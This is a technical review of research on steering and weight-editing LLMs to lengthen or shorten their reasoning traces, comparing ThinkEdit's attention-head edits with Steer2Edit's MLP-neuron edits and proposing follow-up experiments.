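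The 1.5B model's accuracy at different lengths supports Sun and colleagues' view that its jump on MMLU came partly from choosing one of the options more reliably. The unedited model scored 62.8% on the shortest 5% of its MMLU responses, 60.5% on the shortest 20% and about 70.5% on the rest. If very short reasoning were the main cause, accuracy should be much lower at the short end than elsewhere. Instead it is low throughout, on elementary questions that the 8B and 14B models get right more than 95% of the time. (Most of the 1.5B model's MMLU traces are fairly short, however, so this test is not a sharp one.)

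Appending "Wait", which made the text slightly longer, raised the same model's score from 68.5% to 76.6%. Editing 2% of heads raised it to 86.2%, so appending one word achieved almost half of the edit's gain. A model that keeps writing may be more likely to return to the list of options and name one. In that case, length would contribute to the higher score by giving the model another chance to follow the instructions, not by improving its mathematics.

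Multiple-choice format can't explain the gains on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. The grading program might still have missed some correct numbers because the model put them in unexpected places. Sun and colleagues don't report this problem, and reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would show whether it occurs.

### The shortest responses change places

ThinkEdit's most impressive results are for the shortest 5% of responses, but the edit also changes which responses those are. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and one of its five shortest traces leads to a wrong answer. The edit lengthens that trace enough to move it out of the shortest five, but doesn't correct the answer. The sixth-shortest trace, which leads to a correct answer, takes its place. Accuracy among the shortest 5% rises from 80% to 100%, even though the model gives the same answer to every question as before.

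On MATH level 5, the next-shortest responses are 98% to 99% accurate, so this selection effect could be large. After editing 2% of heads, the 8B model's accuracy on its shortest 5% of responses rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. If all of this improvement came from corrected answers, and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would have risen by 0.85 points. It rose by 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.3. After editing 4% of heads, the same calculation also gives 0.85 points, and overall accuracy rose by 1.00. The first result suggests that wrong answers moved out of the shortest group, while the second is consistent with real corrections, so the tables don't show how much of the improvement is due to selection.

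Sun and colleagues could settle this question with the runs they already have. They could use five of the unedited model's ten runs to pick the questions with the shortest traces, then compare the edited model with the unedited model's other five runs on those questions. Using separate runs matters because a trace can be unusually short by chance, and reusing the same runs for the comparison would count any mistakes that came with those short traces against the unedited model.

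Selection doesn't affect the overall gains on GSM8K, because those scores cover the same questions before and after the edit.

### What happens when reasoning stops early?

Stopping the same model at different points on the same question shows directly that too little reasoning can cause errors. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) inserted the end-of-thinking token at various points in a trace and let the model write its final answer. Accuracy was low after very short traces, rose unevenly as traces got longer, and levelled off once the model had completed its first full solution. In the middle stage, the model made up for a shorter trace by writing a longer final answer, as in Sun and colleagues' dance-class example.

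A much bigger model also does substantially worse on the grade-school problems in GSM8K when its reasoning trace is switched off. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-235B with and without its thinking mode. On GSM8K, thinking raised accuracy from 74.8% to 91.5% and average output from 118 words to 1,022. On first-grade problems from another collection, accuracy rose only from 97.4% to 100%, while output grew from 47 words to 320. The two modes may also differ in style and training, so length may not be the only difference between them.

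For the R1-distilled 7B model, Tu and colleagues list GSM8K results for the unmodified model and nine ways of shortening its output. The five settings that averaged 242 to 478 tokens scored between 82.1% and 87.6%, while the five that averaged 794 to 1,214 tokens scored between 88.8% and 91.1%. The methods work by prompting, steering, stopping early or discouraging certain words, so a shared side effect is unlikely to explain all the results. Very short outputs seem to reduce this model's accuracy on GSM8K, but outputs averaging 880 tokens did at least as well as those averaging 1,214.

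### Long and short answers to the same question

Researchers can also hold difficulty fixed without intervening on the model, by comparing answers of different lengths to the same question. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, did this with the distilled 1.5B model that Sun and colleagues edit. They sampled ten answers to each GSM8K and MATH question, ranked each question's answers by length, and averaged accuracy at each rank, so every rank covered the same questions.

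Accuracy was highest for the fourth-shortest answer on GSM8K and the second-shortest on MATH. The shortest answers were thus somewhat less accurate than slightly longer ones, as ThinkEdit's premise requires. But accuracy fell as answers got longer still, and the shortest answer was right for more than 60% of GSM8K questions and more than 70% of MATH questions. An 8,000-token limit may have caused some of the decline on MATH, because the longest answers were the most likely to be cut off.

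*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) left out unfinished traces and still found that short ones did better. On mathematics benchmarks, picking the shortest trace for each question beat picking one at random by 2.2 to 15.7 points and picking the longest by up to 34.5 points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) scaled trace lengths from 0 to 1 within each AIME 2024 problem and found that accuracy rises and then falls with length in R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

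In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length mattered only on questions the model solves some of the time, where accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers. Accuracy was high at almost every length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest. The peak may be partly an artefact, since the study measures each answer's distance from the average correct length in units of the spread among correct answers. If only two of the model's answers to a question are correct, both must lie close to their average on this scale, while wrong answers can lie anywhere.

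Some hard problems seem to need very long traces. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 128 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and found several problems that models rarely solved with shorter traces but solved reliably with much longer ones. The long traces came from a different reasoning method, called Delethink, so trace length was not the only difference.

These samples don't show what would happen if a given trace were longer. A model often writes more after an attempt has gone wrong, so a mistake can lead to a long trace as well as result from one. When comparing traces for the same question, this would make longer ones look harmful even if the extra work helped.

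### The same plan with more words

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, dealt with much of this problem by pairing answers that follow the same plan. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same questions. They then paired answers when one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other and a language model judged that both took the same approach. They did not rewrite any answers, so both were ones the model would naturally give.

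For 13 reasoning models that other groups trained, the longer answer was 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500, which is close to no effect. In Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but it almost vanished once the plan was the same. For five R1-distilled models, the longer answer was 1.9 points more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 2.7. A second judge put the difference at 3.2 points. On GSM8K, the longer answer was 4.6 points more accurate for the distilled 8B model.

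If this is the Llama model that Sun and colleagues edited, 4.6 points is more than half of the 7.2 points it gained on GSM8K when the edit made its traces 55% longer. The comparison is rough because the edit can also change the plan, and the pairs leave out questions where the model never took the same approach at two different lengths. But it makes it plausible that longer reasoning produced a substantial part of the gain.

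Wang and Reid then used a model to label what the longer answers added, without showing it which answers were correct. Restating or elaborating on a step was no more common when the longer answer was the correct one than when the shorter answer was. In the R1-distilled models, checking a step or substituting a result back into the problem was more common when the longer answer was correct.

In a separate experiment, they gave six models concise solutions padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unpadded solutions, between 2.5 points lower and 4.9 points higher. Fuller solutions about as long as the padded ones did better in every model, by 2 to 25 points. So text can get longer without making models much more accurate, which may be what happened when Sun and colleagues appended "Wait".

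Applying this labelling to ThinkEdit could show whether the edited models check their work more often on the GSM8K questions they newly get right. If they don't, the edit must help in some other way, perhaps by making the model write out arithmetic it used to skip.

The results also raise doubts about how far ThinkEdit would generalise. Wang and Reid found no benefit from longer answers in models that other groups had trained with the same base model, teacher and recipe as DeepSeek's. They conclude that the benefit is specific to the weights DeepSeek released. All four models that Sun and colleagues edited were released by DeepSeek.

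## Can weight edits shorten reasoning, and do they work through attention heads?

Weight edits can shorten reasoning, and in the two models tested, they do so mainly through MLP layers. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generalised ThinkEdit's projection and applied it to MLP neurons as well as attention heads, which shortened reasoning traces. Editing heads alone had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the same group's earlier result, in which editing 4% of the heads lengthened GSM8K traces by about half.

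### How Steer2Edit builds an edit

Steer2Edit compares a model's responses to GSM8K training problems, using the 5% with the shortest reasoning traces and the 5% with the longest. Within each group, it averages what each attention block and each MLP block adds to the residual stream. A block's steering vector $v$ is its average for the short group minus its average for the long group, so $v$ points toward short reasoning, the opposite of ThinkEdit's convention.

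The method edits the output projections of attention heads and the output weights of individual MLP neurons. An MLP layer computes a number, called an activation, for each of its thousands of neurons. It multiplies each activation by that neuron's vector of output weights and adds the results to the residual stream.

Write vectors as columns, so that a component with weights $W$ and input $h$ outputs $Wh$. Steer2Edit adds a matrix of rank one to the weights:

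$$\Delta W = \lambda\,u\,k^{\top}$$

For any input, this adds $\lambda\,(k\cdot h)$ times $u$ to the component's output. The researchers choose the three parts in turn.

They want the edit to change the output only along the steering vector, which forces $u=\hat v$, the steering vector scaled to length 1.

The input direction $k$ determines which inputs the edit affects. Before editing, the component's output along the steering vector is $\hat v\cdot Wh$, which equals $(W^{\top}\hat v)\cdot h$. The researchers want the edit to add a large amount on the inputs where this output is already large, so they maximise the correlation between the added and existing outputs. Choosing $k$ parallel to $W^{\top}v$ makes the two proportional and therefore perfectly correlated.

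The size $\lambda$ depends on a score, the cosine between the steering vector and the component's output for its average input $\mu$:

$$g = \cos(v,\,W\mu)$$

The researchers pick all the sizes together to maximise

$$\sum_i g_i\lambda_i - \rho\left(\alpha\sum_i|\lambda_i| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i^2\right)$$

The first sum rewards reinforcing components that write toward short reasoning and suppressing those that write against it. The penalty stops the sizes from growing without limit. The solution is a soft threshold, and the complete edit is

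$$\Delta W = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g|-\rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}\;\hat v\left(\frac{W^{\top}v}{\lVert W^{\top}v\rVert}\right)^{\!\top}$$

The method leaves a component unedited if its score is between $-\rho\alpha$ and $\rho\alpha$. A component whose score equals $\rho$ gets an edit of size 1 for any $\alpha$. Raising $\rho$ therefore shrinks the edits, although the paper calls $\rho$ a budget. Raising $\alpha$ leaves more components unedited, and setting $\alpha=0$ edits nearly all of them. Heads and neurons have separate values of $\rho$ but share one $\alpha$.

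For example, a neuron with output weights $(-3,\,1)$ and a positive average activation has a score of −0.32 when $\hat v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. With $\rho=0.7$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is 0.07 and the edit is −0.39. A score of −0.10 would give an edit of only −0.05, so the edit grows more than proportionally with the size of the score.

### ThinkEdit as a special case

In the same notation, ThinkEdit multiplies the output projection by $I-\hat v\hat v^{\top}$, which amounts to adding

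$$\Delta W = -\hat v\hat v^{\top}W = -\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert\;\hat v\,\hat k^{\top}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^{\top}\hat v}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert}$$

This is Steer2Edit's form with $\lambda$ fixed at $-\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert$. As before, the sign of $v$ doesn't matter. For any other size, the component's new push along the direction is

$$\hat v\cdot W'h = \left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert}\right)\hat v\cdot Wh$$

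Steer2Edit scales a component's existing push up or down by a constant factor, while ThinkEdit reduces it to exactly zero. For the example neuron, $\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert$ is 1. Steer2Edit weakens its push per unit of activation from −1.0 to −0.61, and ThinkEdit's rule would bring it to 0. Because the size of Steer2Edit's edit depends on an angle and not on the size of the weights, it can reverse the push of a component with small weights.

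Steer2Edit's average effect has a simpler description. Reinforcing a component that writes toward short reasoning moves the stream toward short reasoning, and so does suppressing a component that writes the other way. Every edit therefore adds, on average, a push in the same direction:

$$\lambda\,(\hat k\cdot\mu) = |\lambda|\,|\hat k\cdot\mu|$$

The edits within one MLP layer also add up to a single rank-one matrix, however many neurons the method changes, because all the neurons share the same $\hat v$. The layer's extra output is $\hat v$ times a weighted sum of the neuron activations. The edits to the heads of one attention layer combine in the same way. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves more generally that a rank-one update to a value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along one fixed direction, whatever the data.

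Like ThinkEdit's projection, Steer2Edit is therefore steering with a strength that varies from token to token. Sun and colleagues don't report how much it varies. If the 9,728 neurons in a layer of Qwen3-4B fluctuated independently, each with a standard deviation ten times its mean, their equally weighted sum would have a standard deviation of only about 10% of its mean, and the edit would be close to constant steering. Real neurons are correlated, so the variation is probably larger.

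### How much shorter do the traces get?

The length experiments tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Nvidia's mathematics model OpenMath-Nemotron-7B on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA and CodeMMLU, a set of programming questions. At matched accuracy, Steer2Edit produced reasoning traces that were 12.2% shorter on average than those from steering.

The comparison included three steering methods. One adds a multiple of Steer2Edit's vectors to every block. The other two, CAA and ODESteer, act at a single layer a third of the way through the model, and they hardly shortened reasoning. On individual test sets, shorter reasoning under all three methods mostly came with lower accuracy, and Steer2Edit had a better trade-off between length and accuracy on all four sets. The direction came only from GSM8K, a set of math problems, so the advantage carried over to science and programming.

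Some of Steer2Edit's advantage may come from tuning, since it has three parameters to adjust, while steering every block has only one, the strength. The researchers first tried a coarse grid of up to 125 settings and discarded any that produced nonsense on 20 simple prompts. They then searched 16 settings for Qwen and 27 for Nemotron on held-out data, which avoids fitting the test sets but doesn't remove the advantage of having more settings to choose from.

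Shortening reasoning with a weight edit can still reduce accuracy, even if the trade-off is better than with steering. The table gives accuracy and average reasoning length for the standard edit and for a variant in which $k$ is the main input direction of the component's weights (the top singular vector).

| Model and edit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | CodeMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 91.5%, 1,000 | 92.2%, 4,136 | 44.4%, 5,299 | 87.6%, 3,433 |
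| Qwen, variant | 93.6%, 1,613 | 96.9%, 6,389 | 67.5%, 8,780 | 93.9%, 4,622 |
| Nemotron, standard | 88.1%, 1,515 | 94.4%, 3,405 | 30.1%, 7,821 | 75.8%, 5,038 |
| Nemotron, variant | 89.7%, 2,472 | 93.9%, 4,188 | 32.8%, 8,880 | 75.6%, 4,985 |

The unedited Qwen model averaged 6,675 tokens on MATH-500 and 4,324 on CodeMMLU, so the standard edit shortened its traces by 38% and 21%. The variant stayed within 7% of the unedited length on both sets. If the variant's accuracy was also close to the unedited model's, the standard edit lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 23 points on GPQA and 5 on MATH-500. The researchers ranked settings by length, so the one reported here is aggressive, and milder settings presumably lower accuracy less. Nemotron lost much less accuracy, but its CodeMMLU traces were no shorter with the standard edit than with the variant.

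The researchers intended the variant to test their choice of input direction, but it is a weak test in Qwen. They edited only MLP neurons in that model, and each neuron's input is a single number, so changing the input direction can only flip the sign of an edit. When some edits are flipped, their effects partly cancel those of the others, which would explain why the traces hardly got shorter.

### Fine-tuning and single-layer steering as comparisons

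Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the short GSM8K traces they had used to build the steering vector. Updating all the weights gave about the same trade-off between length and accuracy as steering. Training a LoRA adapter that adds a rank-one matrix to each of the model's main weight matrices hardly changed reasoning length.

Steer2Edit attributes the LoRA result to limited capacity. But its own edit to each layer is one rank-one matrix for the attention output and one for the MLP output, and the LoRA adapter covered both, so the adapter could have represented exactly the edit that worked. More likely, the adapter was trained poorly, for example with too few steps or a poor learning rate, or imitating a small set of short traces is a weak way to teach brevity.

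Azizi and colleagues' compression method also failed in this study, although it had shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model by 61% on MATH-500. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, average length rose from 6,675 to 6,715 tokens on MATH-500 and from 4,324 to 4,349 on CodeMMLU. Sun and colleagues attribute this to an overly conservative rule for setting the steering strength. They also used another model to write the concise examples. They did not report results at higher strengths, so it remains unclear whether the direction or only the strength caused the failure.

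They explain the failure of CAA and ODESteer by saying that length depends on neurons spread over many layers, which a change at one layer can't control. But SEAL shortened the distilled 7B model's responses by 22% in one test by acting only at layer 20. A poorly chosen layer would also explain the failure, especially since ThinkEdit's single-layer tests had the strongest effects in the middle of the network.

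### The evidence for MLP layers

The most direct evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who edited MLP neurons and attention heads separately. With $\alpha$ fixed, they gradually strengthened the edits to one type of component while leaving the other unedited. Stronger MLP edits shortened reasoning smoothly and substantially while largely preserving accuracy. Even strong edits to the heads shortened it only marginally.

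Similarly, the best joint settings spread their edits over many MLP neurons in many layers, with heads playing a minor role. On the *Steer2Edit* project page, the researchers conclude that reasoning length is "mostly controlled by MLP Neurons (not attention heads)".

The evidence for this differs between the two models. For Qwen, the coarse search indicated that editing heads had a negligible effect, and the researchers dropped the heads from the final search. For Nemotron, they kept the heads, with $\rho$ between 0.20 and 0.30 for heads and between 0.80 and 0.90 for neurons. At $\alpha=0.15$ and the middle of both ranges, a head with a score of 0.3 gets an edit of size 1.24 and a neuron with the same score gets 0.24, so individual heads get larger edits even though they may contribute little in total.

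The comparison also favours neurons because there are far more of them. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and 9,728 neurons, for a total of 1,152 heads and about 350,000 neurons. If every component received an edit of the same size, the change to the MLP weights, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, would be 17 times as large as the change to the attention weights. Making the head edits stronger should partly compensate, so the weak result for heads is still informative. But the reported tests don't match the total push toward short reasoning between head and neuron edits.

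Whether an edit is dense or sparse depends heavily on the threshold, $\rho\alpha$, which ran from about 0.03 to 0.16 in Qwen's final search. The cosine between two random directions in the model's 2,560 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so around 10% of neurons with random output weights would be edited at the lowest threshold and almost none at the highest. A map with edits everywhere is therefore weaker evidence that length is a distributed property than it appears.

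The map also shows the size of each edit, not its effect. A neuron's average activation affects only the sign of its cosine, so a neuron that is almost always inactive can get the same score as one that is often active. Multiplying each edit by the neuron's average activation would show which neurons contribute most to the effect, and there might be far fewer of them than the map suggests.

Editing everything breaks Qwen. With $\alpha=0$, its accuracy averaged 17.6% and its traces averaged 22,476 tokens. On GSM8K, it wrote 32,274 tokens per problem and got 2% right. Because all the edits push in the same direction, hundreds of thousands of tiny ones can add up to a change large enough to break the model, which may then fail to stop generating.

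### Why might the two studies disagree?

Part of the conflict is only apparent. ThinkEdit (Sun et al.) scored attention heads but not MLP neurons, so it offers no evidence that the neurons matter less. It did find that vectors taken after the MLP steer length about as well as vectors taken after attention. But both are differences in the whole residual stream, and within a layer they differ only by what that layer's MLP adds, so their similar effects don't show how much the MLP contributes.

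The two studies still differ on the effect of editing heads alone, which was large in one and marginal in the other. A likely reason is that they used different models. DeepSeek's distilled models have a terse style and a longer one, and a small edit may be enough to switch them from the first to the second. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still averages 1,000 tokens on GSM8K after an edit that shortens its reasoning. If it has no terse style to switch to, shortening its traces means changing how much it writes at many separate points, and editing a few heads may not do that.

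One study also tries to lengthen reasoning while the other tries to shorten it, and lengthening may be easier when editing heads. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, amplifying the heads linked to reflection lengthened a solution from 31 steps to 84, while suppressing them shortened it only to 29. However, CREST, the full version of their method, cut the distilled 1.5B model's tokens by more than a third on one benchmark by changing heads alone, so direction can't fully explain the studies' different results, at least for that model. Heads that predict the kind of reasoning step aren't unique to DeepSeek's models. Zhang and colleagues found them in the 7B and 32B distilled models, and also in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

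The two methods could also pick different heads because they use different vectors. ThinkEdit compares the entire residual stream between short and long traces, including earlier blocks' outputs, while Steer2Edit compares only the output of the block being edited. Suppose the earlier blocks' total output changes by $(4,\,3)$ from short traces to long ones, and the current attention block's output changes by $(-1,\,2)$. ThinkEdit's length direction is then parallel to $(3,\,5)$ and Steer2Edit's to $(-1,\,2)$, using the long-minus-short sign for both. A head that writes $(2,\,-1)$ pushes slightly toward long reasoning by ThinkEdit's measure, with a cosine of 0.08, but strongly toward short reasoning by Steer2Edit's, with a cosine of −0.8.

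The scores also differ, because ThinkEdit ranks heads by the raw size of their push and Steer2Edit uses only the angle. When Sun and colleagues replaced the cosine in Steer2Edit with a raw projection, Qwen's traces collapsed to 21 tokens and Nemotron's grew to 17,338, with accuracy below 1% in both. This doesn't discredit ThinkEdit's ranking, because Steer2Edit also uses the score to set the size of the edit, so large raw scores produce very large edits. ThinkEdit uses the score only to choose heads, and its projection fixes the size of the edit.

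Steer2Edit's score shares one weakness with ThinkEdit's, since it too can pick a component that behaves the same in long and short traces.

Neither method changes how heads select the tokens they attend to. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* distinguishes a head's value and output matrices, which write information, from its query and key matrices, which select the tokens it reads. Rank-one updates to the query and key matrices shift the residual stream in directions that depend on the context, and these updates contributed meaningfully to the result when the researchers trained all the attention matrices together. A head might therefore influence reasoning length by attending to an unfinished check or a completed answer, and editing its output along one direction could miss most of that influence.

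### An experiment that would decide

The decisive test would compare both kinds of edit in the same two models, a distilled model from ThinkEdit, such as the 8B Llama model, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. At each layer, the researchers would take one length direction from the residual stream and build two edits from it, one using only heads and the other using only MLP neurons. They would scale the edits to move the stream by the same average amount along that direction, and run each edit toward both longer and shorter reasoning. Constant steering by the same amount would be a third condition.

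If editing heads and editing neurons changed length equally at equal push, the disagreement would mostly come from differences in the amount of push used in each study. If constant steering worked just as well, the choice of component would hardly matter. If the MLP edit worked better in both models and both directions, with no more loss of accuracy, that would be good evidence that MLP activations carry information about when to push. If editing heads worked better in the Llama model but editing neurons worked better in Qwen, reasoning length would probably depend on different components in different models.

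Such an experiment would compare ways of changing length, which may not identify the components that set it in an unedited model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, offer a way to score components by their estimated effect on the finished trace, without building a length direction. Their score for component $i$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_{t,i}-h'_{t,i})\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial\log\pi(a_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\,A_t\right]d\beta$$

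Here $h_{t,i}$ is the component's activation at token $t$, $h'_{t,i}$ is a baseline such as zero, and $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability of the token the model wrote. The integral averages over activations between the baseline ($\beta=0$) and the real value ($\beta=1$). The advantage $A_t$ measures how much the token improved the outcome over what was expected. When the outcome is the number of tokens in the trace, a component scores high if it makes choices that lead to long traces more likely.

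Li, Zhang and colleagues apply the score to single coordinates of a layer's hidden state and to learned features. Their test models include the distilled 1.5B model that ThinkEdit edits. The formula also works for other components, so researchers could score every attention head and MLP block in that model on the same scale. They could then check the ranking by replacing each top component's output with its average and measuring how much the variation in reasoning length across questions falls.
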